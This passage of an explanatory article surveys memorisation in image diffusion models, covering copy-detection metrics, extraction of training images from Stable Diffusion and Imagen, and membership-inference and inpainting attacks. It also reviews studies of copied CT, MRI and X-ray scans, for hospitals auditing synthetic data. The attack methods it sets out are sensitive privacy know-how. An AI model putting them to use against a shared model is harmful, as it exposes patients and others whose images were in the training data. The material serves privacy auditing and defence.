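CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels, and two skies of a similar blue barely differ at any pixel. A copied car with slightly blurred edges can therefore be further from its source in pixel distance than two different skies are from each other. The group also tried structural similarity and the distance between CLIP embeddings, which come from a network trained to match images with captions, but neither reliably identified the copies.

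### Comparing the nearest image with its neighbours

The solution was to ask whether the nearest training image is unusually near for that particular generated image. Carlini and colleagues replaced the plain distance with

$$r(\hat{x}) = \frac{\ell_2(\hat{x},x)}{\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{y\in S}\ell_2(\hat{x},y)},$$

where $x$ is the nearest training image to the generated image $\hat{x}$, and $S$ is the set of the $n$ nearest. They set $n$ to 50 and $\alpha$ to 0.5. With those settings, a value below 1 means that the nearest image is less than half as far away as the 50 nearest are on average.

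The table has worked examples for one image of sky and one true copy. The nearest distances are those the group reported for two real cases, and the other distances are illustrative.

| | New picture of a sky | Copy of a training image |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest training image | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Distance to second nearest | 0.061 | 0.22 |
| Mean distance to 50 nearest | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Distance ratio, with $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.06 / 0.035 = 1.71 | 0.07 / 0.12 = 0.58 |
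| Nearest divided by second nearest | 0.98 | 0.32 |

The sky image is closer to its nearest neighbour than the copy is to its source, so any fixed distance cut-off loose enough to catch the copy would also flag the sky image. The ratio of the nearest neighbour's distance to the distances of other nearby images separates the two, because the sky image has dozens of neighbours at about the same distance and the copy has only one neighbour that close.

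With this measure, the group found copies of 1,280 different CIFAR-10 training images among the million images they generated, or about 2.5% of the training set. When they varied $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 0.7 and $n$ from 10 to 100, the count stayed within 30% of the original, or between about 900 and 1,660.

The 2.5% also comes from 16 models combined, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10. The group pooled 65,536 images from each. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that the count relied on having several models and a known, searchable training set. The group also generated a million images from each of two ready-made diffusion models trained on all of CIFAR-10, and found 232 and 301 copied training images. Five ready-made GANs gave between 49 and 150.

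Some images seem to be easy to copy whatever the model. In one comparison, a diffusion setup reproduced 1,280 training images and a GAN reproduced 361, and 244 images were in both sets. If each had copied a random set of images, the overlap would have been about 10.

### The one-third rule

Dodson and colleagues used a simpler rule, which flags a generated image if its nearest training image is less than a third as far away as the second nearest. The rule comes from Yoon and colleagues (2023), who argue in *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize When They Fail to Memorize* that a diffusion model either memorises or produces new images, but not both. In the table, the rule narrowly flags the copy, which has a ratio of 0.32, while the sky's ratio is far above the threshold.

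Both rules can miss a copy when the training set contains near-duplicates, but the one-third rule fails much more easily. Suppose the copied image in the table appears twice in the training set. The nearest and second-nearest distances are then both 0.07, so their ratio is 1 and the rule misses the copy. The 50-neighbour ratio barely changes. With the same illustrative distances, the training set would need about 30 versions of the image before that ratio rose above 1. Collections of CT slices inherently have this problem because neighbouring slices of one patient look alike. Someone using the one-third rule on scans would need to keep only one slice from each group of similar ones when choosing the second neighbour.

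The ratios can also miss copies when many training images lie close together. If a model reproduced a training picture of a sky with a slight change in shade, dozens of other training skies might be almost as close, and neither rule could tell the copy from a new sky.

### How labels can switch copying on

Gu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, used the one-third rule to study what makes a model copy. They trained models on CIFAR-10 without flipping or otherwise altering the images, generated 10,000 images from each model, and counted the share that met the rule. A standard model trained on all 50,000 images produced no copies by this rule. Smaller training sets led to copying, as Dodson and colleagues also found, but the effect of labels was more surprising.

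Some diffusion models take a class label, such as "dog", along with the noise. Gu and colleagues compared models with no labels, models with the true class labels, and models with a unique label for each training image. The table shows the highest percentage of copies they saw during training.

| Training images | No labels | True class labels | A unique label for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.09 | 96.59 | 100.00 |
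| 2,000 | 60.93 | 79.46 | 99.88 |
| 3,000 | 34.60 | 55.62 | 99.89 |
| 4,000 | 17.12 | 37.59 | 99.57 |
| 5,000 | 9.00 | 23.00 | 99.66 |

They then gave unique labels to all 50,000 images. More than 65% of the generated images were copies, while the model without labels stayed at 0% through the same amount of training.

When the researchers replaced the true classes with ten random ones, the model copied about as much as before. At 5,000 images, using 1,000 random labels raised the rate from about 10% to over 90%. The model copies more when fewer images share a label, because the ideal denoiser described earlier then averages only over the training images that carry the requested label. If only one image carries it, that image gets all the weight at every noise level. The label then identifies a single image, as specific captions did in the Somepalli group's follow-up, and patient numbers used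 as labels would do the same.

*Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) supports this pattern, measuring memorisation by reconstruction error instead of by counting copies. In its experiments, a CIFAR-10 model memorised more when it was retrained with more machine-made classes.

Fine-tuning a large public model gave milder results. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 400 photographs in ten classes, and 46.89% of the generated images were copies when the prompts named the class, against 21.95% when every prompt was "a picture". With 2,000 photographs, the rates fell to 0.21% and 0.06%. Training only an add-on to the network resulted in less copying. The smallest add-on they tried produced no copies, while 8.77% of the images from the largest were copies when it was trained on the 400 photographs and the prompts named the class.

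The 0% for the unlabelled model may partly reflect the batch size. Carlini and colleagues found roughly one distinct copy per 4,000 images from ready-made CIFAR-10 models, so a batch of 10,000 from such a model could contain none. However, the two studies used different models and rules.

### Stable Diffusion and agreement among repeated images

For Stable Diffusion, Carlini and colleagues looked for copies without searching the training images. A model that starts from different random noise each time should generate different images. If it keeps generating almost the same one, it is probably reproducing something it memorised.

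Before they could use this, they needed prompts likely to trigger copies. They computed a CLIP embedding of 512 numbers for each of the 160 million training images they considered and looked for pairs with very similar embeddings. They then generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated images, 175 million in all.

For each caption, they linked any two of the 500 pictures that were nearly identical. If at least 10 pictures were all linked to one another, they predicted that the model had memorised a training image. They chose the threshold of 10 by hand to keep false alarms acceptably low.

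Plain pixel distance was unreliable here too, because it rated pictures with the same grey background as similar. The group therefore divided each picture into 16 square tiles, measured the distance between tiles in the same position, and kept the largest distance, so two pictures count as close only if all their tiles are close.

The group used the training images at the end, to grade the predictions. They found 94 generated images within 0.15 of a training image. They then inspected the 1,000 highest-ranked candidates by eye and found another 13 near-copies beyond that distance, for a total of 107. The ranking placed 50 copies ahead of the first false alarm. When the list was extended to include all 107, more than half of the images on it were still copies.

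That is about one memorised image for every 3,300 captions, from a set the researchers chose because copying was likely. The figure isn't comparable with the Somepalli group's 1.88%, which counts individual images and includes partial matches. The method also misses images that the model reproduces less often. If a caption produced a copy of its training image once in 100 attempts, 500 attempts would give about five copies, and the rule of 10 would usually miss them.

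Carlini and colleagues found that 58% of the images they extracted were photographs with a recognisable person as the main subject. They warned that a model trained on medical data would probably leak images from that data instead.

Agreement between generated images would be harder to interpret for scans, because two normal chest X-rays from the same angle look alike. A hospital would first have to learn how often unrelated synthetic scans agree. The method also depends on having a prompt. A model that takes no prompt generates a different subject each time, so a copied scan that turned up twice in 500 images would not stand out. Where prompts exist, an outsider may not need the training captions, because medical captions often follow a common format that is easy to guess.

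### Imagen and images that appear only once

Most of the images Carlini and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. This is partly because of how they chose the prompts, and it offers little guidance for a hospital whose training data may contain each scan only once. They therefore also tested Imagen, a Google text-to-image model with 2 billion parameters, compared with 890 million for Stable Diffusion.

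"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" reports that Imagen had memorised 23 of 1,000 images, in a test that generated 500 images for each of the 1,000 most duplicated prompts. The paper describes this rate as much higher than Stable Diffusion's, but the comparison is uneven because the Stable Diffusion test used 350,000 prompts, most of them for less duplicated images than Imagen's top 1,000.

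The test of unusual images is more relevant to private data. The group defined outliers as the training images with the largest average CLIP distance to their 1,000 nearest training images. They tried to extract the 500 strongest outliers from Imagen and succeeded with three, none of which had a duplicate in the training set. The same method extracted none of the 10,000 outliers tried on Stable Diffusion.

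Three in 500 is a small count, but it shows that a large model can reproduce an image that appeared only once in its training set. The group suspects that Imagen's greater size, longer training and smaller dataset explain the difference from Stable Diffusion. A patient with a rare deformity would be an outlier in a hospital's collection, so a check that samples typical outputs could miss the patients whose scans are easiest to recognise.

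### What removing duplicates achieved

Duplicated training images are the most likely to be reproduced, so one remedy is to remove the duplicates before training. Carlini and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10. They removed the 5,275 of its 50,000 images that a standard tool marked as near-duplicates of others, retrained, and again generated a million images. The number of copied training images fell 23%, from 1,280 to 986.

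The drop may not measure the effect of deduplication alone. The paper describes the 986 as coming from one model trained on the reduced set, while the 1,280 came from 16 models trained on halves of the full set. Even if deduplication caused the whole drop, most of the copying remained. The group expected a larger effect on web-scale models, where repetition and copying are more strongly correlated. Consistent with this, the Somepalli group later found that Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose developers had removed many repeated images, reproduced almost none of the known duplicates.

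Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, extracted images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and Midjourney v4. Some were "template verbatims", generated images that keep most of a training image intact while part of it varies. These copies are harder to find, and Webster reports that they persist even in systems whose developers deduplicated the training set.

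Detecting partial copies requires finding the source image and masking the part that varies, because a distance computed over the whole image can miss them. For example, if a tenth of a picture changes by 0.6 and the rest is identical, the pixel distance is $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.6^2} \approx 0.19$. This is above the 0.15 limit, so the picture would not count as extracted even though nine-tenths of it is a copy.

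### Detectors that read the model's internal signals

Checking whether generated images agree takes hundreds of generations for each prompt. Several detectors from 2026 instead use the model's intermediate values during generation, so they need neither the training images nor a finished picture. Asthana and Belagiannis (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models Through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability*, compare the network's output with and without the prompt, because a memorised prompt pulls the model unusually strongly towards one image. *Broken Memories* tracks the size of each denoising step and flags a run when the size leaves the range seen with ordinary prompts. For models that take no prompt, Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, monitor two signals over 18 denoising steps and set the threshold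 so that the chance of ever flagging a new image stays below a chosen limit. At a limit of 5%, their detectors caught more than 99% of the runs that ended in copies, often about halfway through. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models Through Thermodynamic Singularity*, test the model as a whole. In theory, if a model has memorised separate images, its pull towards them must keep growing as the noise approaches zero. The absence of this growth therefore indicates that the model has not memorised separate images, although other causes of growth mean that its presence is not proof of memorisation.

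These detectors do well on their benchmarks. Asthana and Belagiannis report an AUC of 0.994 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from a single starting noise, and the best result in *Broken Memories* is above 0.999. But both tests mixed ordinary prompts with 500 that earlier work had shown to be memorised, so about half the prompts were memorised. Memorised prompts are much rarer in practice. With one starting noise, Asthana and Belagiannis report catching 93.5% of memorised prompts and wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. At those rates, a detector run on the 350,000 captions from the extraction study would flag about 100 of the 107 memorised captions and about 3,500 others.

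The detectors also depend on nearest-neighbour searches to define a copy. Jing and colleagues labelled a run as memorised if its final image scored above 0.9 on SSCD against some training image, and as new if it scored below 0.5. They left out the runs in between, which would be the hardest to classify. A hospital could use such a detector to choose which synthetic scans to inspect first, but a person would still need the real scans to confirm that a flagged scan was a copy.

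### What a search for copies leaves out

Extraction is the most visible way for a model to reveal its training data, but other ways reach far more images. Carlini and colleagues also ran membership inference on CIFAR-10 models, using the fact that a model usually removes noise more accurately from pictures it has trained on. The attacker adds a known amount of noise to a picture, asks the model to estimate it, and measures the error. The attack works poorly when there is so little noise that the model can remove it from any picture, or so much that it can't remove it from any. The best results came from early in the noise schedule, between steps 50 and 300 of 1,000.

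A single cut-off on this error works badly, for the same reason that a fixed pixel distance does. Some pictures are easier to denoise than others, whether or not the model trained on them. The group's main attack therefore judges the error on a separate scale for each picture. The attacker trains extra models, some with the picture in their training set and some without, records each model's error on the picture, and checks which kind of model the target resembles.

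In an invented example, models trained on a detailed scan have an average error of 0.030 on it, and models trained without it have 0.036. A target model with an error of 0.031 was probably trained on the scan. For a plainer scan, the two averages might be 0.010 and 0.012, so an error of 0.012 would suggest that the model was not trained on it, even though that error is far lower than 0.031. In the group's tests, the single cut-off reached an AUC of 0.613, barely better than chance, and the picture-by-picture method reached 0.982.

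At a false positive rate of 1%, that method correctly identified about 71% of the training images, while the extraction test on the same collection recovered 2.5%. A search for copies would therefore miss most of the training images that an attacker with the model could identify. Deleting the copied pictures from the generated set would not change the model, so the attacker could still identify the same 71%.

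The comparison is imperfect because the 71% comes from models that took class labels and the 2.5% from models that took none, although the group repeated the membership results on unlabelled models in an appendix. This kind of membership inference also requires access to the model and enough similar data to train extra models, so the gap matters most to a hospital that shares its model. A hospital that publishes only a fixed set of images prevents this particular attack.

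How useful the 71% result would be to an attacker also depends on how many candidates there are. If 1,000 of a region's 100,000 patients were in the training set, the attack would flag about 710 of them and 990 people who were not. An improved version, which averaged the error over several noise samples and over mirrored pictures, identified 44% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. In the same region, it would flag about 440 members and 99 others.

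Extraction and membership inference also pick out different images. Extraction mostly finds duplicates, but in the preprint, Carlini and colleagues report that the images hardest to identify by membership inference were all duplicates, because removing one copy leaves an identical one in the training set and membership is no longer a meaningful question. The easiest to identify were images that looked out of place in CIFAR-10. A copy check can therefore find no copy of an unusual patient's image even when the patient's presence in the training data is easy to detect.

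An attacker who already holds part of a training picture can use the model to help reconstruct the rest, as well as to confirm that the picture was in the training set. The group hid the left half of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, had the models fill in each gap 5,000 times, and kept the ten most promising results. The reconstructions were much closer to the originals when the model had trained on the picture. A search for whole copies among ordinary outputs would not reveal this, because those outputs are generated without half a picture as a prompt.

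As training continued and the generated images improved, the share of training images that the attack identified at a 1% false positive rate rose from 7% to nearly 100%. Larger models also tended to leak more, though the trend was less regular. At a 5% false positive rate, the attack identified 17.3% of training images from a model with 25 million parameters and 42.6% from one with 130 million.

Training many extra models takes a lot of compute, so Carlini and colleagues suggest a test that developers can do with a single training run. Before training, the developer makes a pool of random-noise images, called canaries, and adds some of them to the training set. If the finished model denoises these more accurately than the ones left out, it has retained information about individual images. In their trial, some canaries reached the highest possible score after being added to the training set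 only twice. They caution that a single run may underestimate the leak in models that leak less.

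## Copies of patient scans in CT, MRI and X-ray models

Carlini and colleagues expected a model trained on medical data to leak that data, but their tests used everyday pictures. *Investigating Data Memorization in 3D Latent Diffusion Models for Medical Image Synthesis* (2023) reported an early test on scans. Its models reproduced 59% of their heart CT training images and 33% of their knee MRI images, according to *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models*. Members of the group that ran the 2023 study then published a larger one, *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* (Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues, 2025), which covered four types of scan and set its similarity threshold using real images not used to train the models.

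On average, the models in the larger study reproduced 37.2% of their training images, and 68.7% of the images they generated were copies, according to the January 2025 preprint. The study later appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) gives the journal version's figures as over 37% and nearly 70%.

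### Four collections and seven models

The smallest collection was 242 small blocks of heart CT from 51 patients, each surrounding a plaque in a coronary artery. The others were 904 knee MRI volumes, 1,000 brain MRI volumes from 443 patients, and 10,000 chest X-rays from 2,587 patients. For each collection, the group also kept some real images out of the models' training data.

All the models were latent diffusion models, which compress each image into a shorter code, denoise the codes, and turn the finished code back into an image. This keeps the computation for 3D scans manageable. The models took no labels or prompts. The group trained two widely used 3D designs, MedDiff and MONAI, on each of the three volume collections, and a 2D version of MONAI on the X-rays. Each model then generated as many images as it had trained on.

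### How the detector works

Dar and colleagues trained a network on each collection in much the same way as SSCD, so that altered versions of one scan get similar embeddings and different scans get dissimilar ones. A training step takes a batch of scans and makes an altered version of each, such as a flipped or rotated one. For scan $i$, with embedding $e_i$ and altered version $e_i'$, the main term of the training objective is

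$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log\frac{\exp\left(s(e_i,e_i')/T\right)}{\sum_{j\neq i}\exp\left(s(e_i,e_j)/T\right)},$$

where $s$ is cosine similarity, $T$ is a constant, and the sum runs over every other image in the batch, including the altered version of scan $i$. The finished network reduces a 3D scan to 32 numbers and an X-ray to 128.

The detector then compares embeddings by Pearson correlation, written $r$ below. For each training image $x_i$, it finds the most similar image in the held-out set $H$ and the most similar image in the synthetic set $S$:

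$$v_i = \max_{h\in H} r(x_i,h), \qquad g_i = \max_{z\in S} r(x_i,z).$$

The threshold $\tau$ is the 95th percentile of the $v_i$ values, so 95% of training images have no held-out image more similar to them than $\tau$. The detector classifies $x_i$ as memorised if $g_i$ is above $\tau$. In one experiment $\tau$ was 0.52. The procedure for setting $\tau$ works with any embedding.

This search starts with each real image and looks for its closest match among the synthetic ones, the reverse of the usual copy check. It checks whether any synthetic image reproduces a particular patient's scan, which is what that patient would want to know.

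### What the 95th percentile implies

The threshold is set so that 5% of the training images have a held-out neighbour above it, even though the held-out images are not copies. A model that copied nothing, and whose images were as varied as real ones, would therefore still have about 5% of its training images flagged. For the X-rays, chance resemblance would account for about 500 of the 10,000 training images, far fewer than the 3,260 (32.6%) that were flagged.

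The 5% figure holds only if the held-out and synthetic sets are the same size, as they were for the brain scans and X-rays. For the heart scans, the group used 58 held-out images and 242 synthetic ones, and for the knees 226 and 904. Each training image had about four times as many chances to resemble a synthetic image as a held-out one. If those chances were independent, the 5% could rise to as much as $1-0.95^4$, or about 19%. The heart and knee models reproduced 40% to 48% of their training images by this test, so chance alone cannot explain the result, though it probably accounts for some of it.

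### Training images copied and synthetic images that are copies

| Collection | Model | Training images copied | Synthetic images that are copies | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart CT | MedDiff | 43.8% | 91.7% | 97.6% | 93.1% |
| Heart CT | MONAI | 40.5% | 83.1% | 88.4% | 94.7% |
| Knee MRI | MedDiff | 40.2% | 76.1% | 95.4% | 90.6% |
| Knee MRI | MONAI | 48.2% | 87.4% | 100% | 85.5% |
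| Brain MRI | MedDiff | 24.8% | 37.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Brain MRI | MONAI | 30.8% | 51.0% | 80.6% | 94.3% |
| Chest X-ray | MONAI, 2D | 32.6% | 54.5% | 83.3% | 94.2% |

The share of training images that a model copies can differ from the share of its synthetic images that are copies, because it can copy the same scan many times. If a model trained on ten scans makes ten images, and seven of them reproduce the same two scans, it has copied 20% of the training images, but 70% of the synthetic images are copies. The first figure measures how many patients' scans have been exposed, and the second is the relevant one for someone who wants new data for research.

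Repeated copies also limit the first share, the proportion of training images reproduced. If a model only returned training images at random, and generated as many images as the training set contains, it would reproduce about 63% of the set, because some images would come up more than once and others not at all. At the MedDiff heart model's copy rate of 91.7%, random copying would reproduce about 60%. The measured 43.8% suggests that the model was more likely to copy some scans than others, although missed copies could also lower the figure.

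Generating more images exposes more patients. When the group generated 500, 1,000 and 2,000 images with a model trained on brain scans, the share of training images copied rose from 20.8% to 31.5% and then 49.7%. The share of synthetic images that were copies stayed at about 49%. The 37.2% average therefore applies only to datasets of one particular size.

### Agreement with manual labels

To test the threshold, one person labelled 100 random training images and their nearest synthetic images as copies or not. The table gives the detector's sensitivity and specificity against these labels. The group left out MedDiff's brain images because they had severe artefacts, but the 37.2% average still includes that model's 24.8%.

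These error rates allow a rough correction of the reported shares. If $f$ is the share of images flagged and $p$ is the false positive rate, the true share is about $(f-p)/(\text{sensitivity}-p)$. For the X-rays this gives (0.326 − 0.058)/(0.833 − 0.058), or 35%, against the 32.6% reported. Across the six models tested, the corrected shares run from 34% to 42%. The detector's errors therefore don't change the main finding, though each estimate is based on only 100 pairs. Radiologists later graded some of the flagged images and judged most of them to be copies, many with small structural differences.

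The manual check could miss copies because the labeller saw only the synthetic image that the network had ranked first. If the network ranked an unrelated image above a true copy, the labeller would have marked the pair as "not a copy", and the miss would not have lowered the sensitivity.

The detector flagged 10.8% of the training images when the group trained it with batches of 32 X-rays, and 32.6% with batches of 64 or 128. A small batch gives the network few different scans to tell apart, so it learns less about what distinguishes one patient from another. The length of the embedding made little difference. Using the same images and threshold rule, a hospital with a badly trained detector could report only a third of the copying that a better one would find.

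### False alarms grow with the synthetic pool

Dar and colleagues also ran the detector on real images that the models had not trained on, so every flag was a false alarm. The table shows these results beside those for the training images.

| Collection | Synthetic images generated | Training images flagged | Unused real images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 500 | 20.8% | 1.2% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 31.5% | 2.2% |
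| Brain MRI | 2,000 | 49.7% | 4.6% |
| Chest X-ray | 5,000 | 21.0% | 3.8% |
| Chest X-ray | 10,000 | 32.7% | 5.9% |
| Chest X-ray | 20,000 | 46.0% | 9.5% |

The more synthetic images there are, the more likely a real scan is to resemble one of them by chance. With 10,000 synthetic X-rays, the false positive rate was close to the 5% that the threshold was set to allow, and it rose by about 60% each time the number of images doubled. If that continued, a check against 80,000 images would wrongly flag roughly a quarter of patients whose scans were not in the training data. Dar and colleagues conclude that their approach suits smaller synthetic datasets, and add that false alarms may be acceptable when the main concern is to catch actual copies.

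The checker could deal with much of the problem by setting the threshold with a held-out set as large as the planned release, or by running the same search on unused real images and reporting both rates. The second option is easier for a hospital with few scans to spare. It also makes the result easier to interpret, since the 46.0% rate means little unless readers know that the search would also flag 9.5% of unused real images.

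The direction of the search determines which pool's size matters. When the checker searches the real images for the closest match to each synthetic image, the number of real candidates stays the same however many images the model makes. Accordingly, the share of synthetic X-rays wrongly flagged as copies of real images not used in training stayed at about 8% for all three synthetic pool sizes. For the brain scans, however, the share rose from 1.4% to 5.0%.

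### What raises or lowers copying

#### Training length

The number of copied training images rose with training time in all four collections. The usual quality score, FID, did not reflect this increase. It compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. For the X-rays, FID stopped improving after about 33,000 training steps, while the main model trained for 200,000. Stopping earlier would probably have reduced quality only slightly and exposed fewer patients.

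Copying training images can even improve FID. Deo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Calibrated Memorization Index (MI) for Detecting Training Data Leakage*, replaced up to 45% of a test set of MRI slices with training slices and found that FID improved as the share of copies grew.

#### Size of the training set

Dar and colleagues trained X-ray models on datasets of three sizes, using two training schedules. The first trained every model on each image 3,000 times. The second trained every model for 100,000 steps, so images in larger datasets were used fewer times.

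| Training X-rays | Copied, 3,000 passes through the set | Copied, 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 54.7% | 54.7% |
| 10,000 | 33.2% | 11.2% |
| 20,000 | 17.7% | 5.7% |

Larger training sets reduced copying in both cases, and by much more when each image was also shown to the model fewer times. This fits Bonnaire and colleagues' finding that copying begins after a certain number of steps per training image. It may also explain why Thalhammer and colleagues found no copies in their chest CT study, which used 200,000 training slices and showed each one to the model 80 times in the main stage of training.

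With 3,000 passes, the number of copied X-rays rose from about 2,700 to 3,300 to 3,500 as the percentage fell. Dar and colleagues found this surprising, but false positives could explain it. If each model generated as many images as it had trained on, as in the main experiment, the rates above predict about 190, 590 and 1,900 false positives. Subtracting these leaves roughly 2,500, 2,700 and 1,600 copies, so the number no longer rises steadily.

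Dombrowski and Kainz (2026), in *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging*, found a similar effect of dataset size without using a similarity threshold. They added an artificial mark to one chest X-ray in the training set, trained a model, and used two classifiers to look for the mark and for the X-ray that carried it. In about 30,000 generated images, a model trained on 875 X-rays reproduced the marked one 47 times. The count fell to five with 1,750 training images and to one with 3,500. The models either left out the mark or reproduced the whole image around it, and never put the mark on a new patient.

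#### Model size and augmentation

Smaller networks generally copied less. An X-ray model with 25 million parameters reproduced 5.1% of its training images, compared with 32.6% for one with 171 million and 30.9% for one with 270 million. In the knee and brain models, copying also dropped sharply only at the smallest size. Size made almost no difference on the heart scans, possibly because even the smallest network could store 242 small blocks.

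Augmentation had the largest effect on the X-rays. Each time an image was used in training, it had a 50% chance of being flipped and a 50% chance of being rotated by up to five degrees. The share of training X-rays copied fell from 32.6% to 5.6%, and the share of synthetic X-rays that were copies fell from 54.5% to 7.3%. For the MONAI brain model, the share of training images copied fell from 30.8% to 6.3%. It fell less for the heart model, from 40.5% to 36.0%, and for the knee model, from 48.2% to 27.1%. Some of the augmented brain images looked unrealistic.

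The 5.6% for augmented X-rays is about the same as the 5.9% that the detector flagged among images the model had never seen, so there is no evidence from this test that the augmented model copied training images. However, about 590 false flags could hide a few dozen real copies. The group also printed pairs in which the augmented model had reproduced a training X-ray recognisably, but with a wire missing or the "L" side marker blurred. Augmentation may therefore replace exact copies with slightly altered ones, which a detector is less likely to flag.

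### Other kinds of generator

The study's results only partly support the claim in its abstract that diffusion models are more prone to memorisation than other generators. On the three collections of 3D scans, an autoregressive model, which builds a scan piece by piece from a learned set of image parts, reproduced 49.6%, 58.3% and 40.2% of the heart, knee and brain training images, more than either diffusion model. A GAN reproduced far fewer, but its 3D images were not realistic, and most of the images flagged as copies shared only broad outlines with the training scans.

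The X-ray comparison supports the abstract. A GAN produced images of reasonable quality and had 3.2% of its training images flagged, which is below the false positive rate. The autoregressive model's 2.6% is less informative because its X-rays were poor, and a model that cannot produce a convincing scan would also be unable to copy one convincingly. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* describes an earlier comparison by Akbar and colleagues that also found diffusion models more likely than a GAN to memorise brain MRI and chest X-rays, particularly with small training sets.

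### DeepSSIM, a detector built for anatomy

*A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models* introduced DeepSSIM in 2025. It starts from an existing formula, the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images window by window:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average brightness in a window, $\sigma^2$ is the variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ measures how much the brightness of the two images varies together, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. Identical images score 1. SSIM responds well to fine anatomy, but it is slow and fails if one image is slightly rotated.

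DeepSSIM trains a network to predict the SSIM that two brain slices would have if they were aligned. For each training pair, it aligns a synthetic slice with a real one and calculates their SSIM. It then flips, rotates or changes the contrast of both images, and the network learns to make the cosine similarity of their embeddings match that SSIM. The trained network can compare images without aligning them. A score of 0.85 or more counts as a duplicate, and a score between 0.6 and 0.85 counts as a similar image. DeepSSIM compared about 145 million pairs in just over a minute, while SSIM took almost ten hours.

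To get enough copies for testing, DeepSSIM's developers trained a model that was likely to memorise. They used 2,195 brain slices, repeated each slice up to 15 times, and gave each its own prompt, which included the subject's identification number. Three experts labelled 13,170 pairs of real and synthetic slices. DeepSSIM found 91.8% of the duplicates, and 88.7% of the pairs it flagged were duplicates. For a version retrained on chest X-rays, these figures were 82.0% and 61.3%.

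These results depended on the labels. Scardace and colleagues, from the same group, relabelled a new set of 8,780 pairs with a stricter definition, under which every anatomical structure in an exact duplicate must match. About 4% of the pairs qualified. DeepSSIM still found 91.2% of them, but only 32.5% of its duplicate calls were correct. The group's improved version, DeepSSIM++, raised the share of correct calls to 74.8% but found only 68.6% of the duplicates. To avoid depending on the choice of threshold, the next table shows how many exact duplicates each method finds when it wrongly flags 5% of the other pairs.

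| Method | Aligned pairs | Pairs with flips, rotations or contrast changes |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 100% | 11.7% |
| SSCD | 54.0% | 27.5% |
| Detector of Dar and colleagues | 23.1% | 14.5% |
| DeepSSIM | 71.9% | 59.5% |
| DeepSSIM++ | 94.3% | 91.2% |

SSCD, the standard choice for web images, misses nearly half of the brain duplicates even when the slices are aligned. The detector of Dar and colleagues found only 1.8% of the duplicates at its own threshold, whether the DeepSSIM group rebuilt it from the published description or used the official code. Yet Dar and colleagues measured a sensitivity of at least 80% on their own data. The brain slices in the DeepSSIM tests may be a harder case, because removing the skull and aligning every brain to a common template makes different patients look more alike. The batch-size experiment also showed that the detector is sensitive to how it is trained.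 If it misses copies this often on other collections, the 37.2% average is too low.

Thresholds do not carry over well either. Scardace and colleagues applied DeepSSIM's original cut-offs to the relabelled pairs, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall across the three categories, fell from 68.3% to 41.3%. They expect each new dataset to need its own calibration. Deo and colleagues built calibration into their score by repeatedly drawing two random subsets of the training set and measuring the average similarity between images in one and their nearest neighbours in the other. They then express each new image's similarity as the number of standard deviations above that average. In tests on brain, knee and spine MRI, the score separated planted copies from new slices perfectly when the copies were exact or slightly noisy. The AUC fell to 0.758 for copies rotated by five degrees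 and to about 0.73 for flipped copies. The heart CT models of Dar and colleagues produced such flipped and rotated copies after training with augmentation.

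## What expert eyes can and cannot settle

Accuracy figures for copy detectors usually depend on a person deciding which images are copies. The sensitivity and specificity that Dar and colleagues report for their detector are based on one person's labels. When Scardace and colleagues labelled new pairs of brain slices by a stricter definition, most of the pairs that DeepSSIM flagged as duplicates did not qualify. A hospital that asks a radiologist to look over its synthetic scans needs to know how far it can trust such judgements.

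### Two raters and 100 synthetic scans

In *RELICT-NI*, Aydin, Koch and colleagues (2025) asked two senior raters to judge 100 synthetic brain scans, then used their judgements to test seven similarity measures. Half were head CTs showing bleeding in the brain. A diffusion model generated them after training on 774 real scans, a first scan and a follow-up for each of 387 patients at four Japanese hospitals. The other half were MRI scans of the circle of Willis, a ring of arteries at the base of the brain. A GAN trained on 1,782 real scans generated these, so the artery results are evidence about expert inspection but not about diffusion models.

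Comparing every synthetic scan with every training scan by eye would have meant 127,800 pairs, so the group paired each synthetic scan only with the training scan that had the smallest root mean square error (RMSE), the same pixel distance that Carlini and colleagues used. Each rater viewed the pairs side by side and scored them from 1 ("certainly not a replica") to 4 ("certainly replica"). A 3 or 4 counted as a copy, and the scale had no midpoint, so raters had to decide one way or the other. When they disagreed, each looked at the pair again.

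The group defines a replica as a synthetic image identical to a training image in its anatomical or pathological features. But a score of 3 allows minor differences in both, so the raters used a looser standard than the definition.

| | Head CT (diffusion model) | Brain arteries (GAN) |
|---|---|---|
| Scans the raters called copies | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Pairs on which the raters agreed | 46 of 50 (92%) | 41 of 50 (82%) |
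| Best balanced accuracy, pixel and feature measures | 1.00 | below 0.72 |
| Best balanced accuracy, outline measures | 0.98 | 0.80 |

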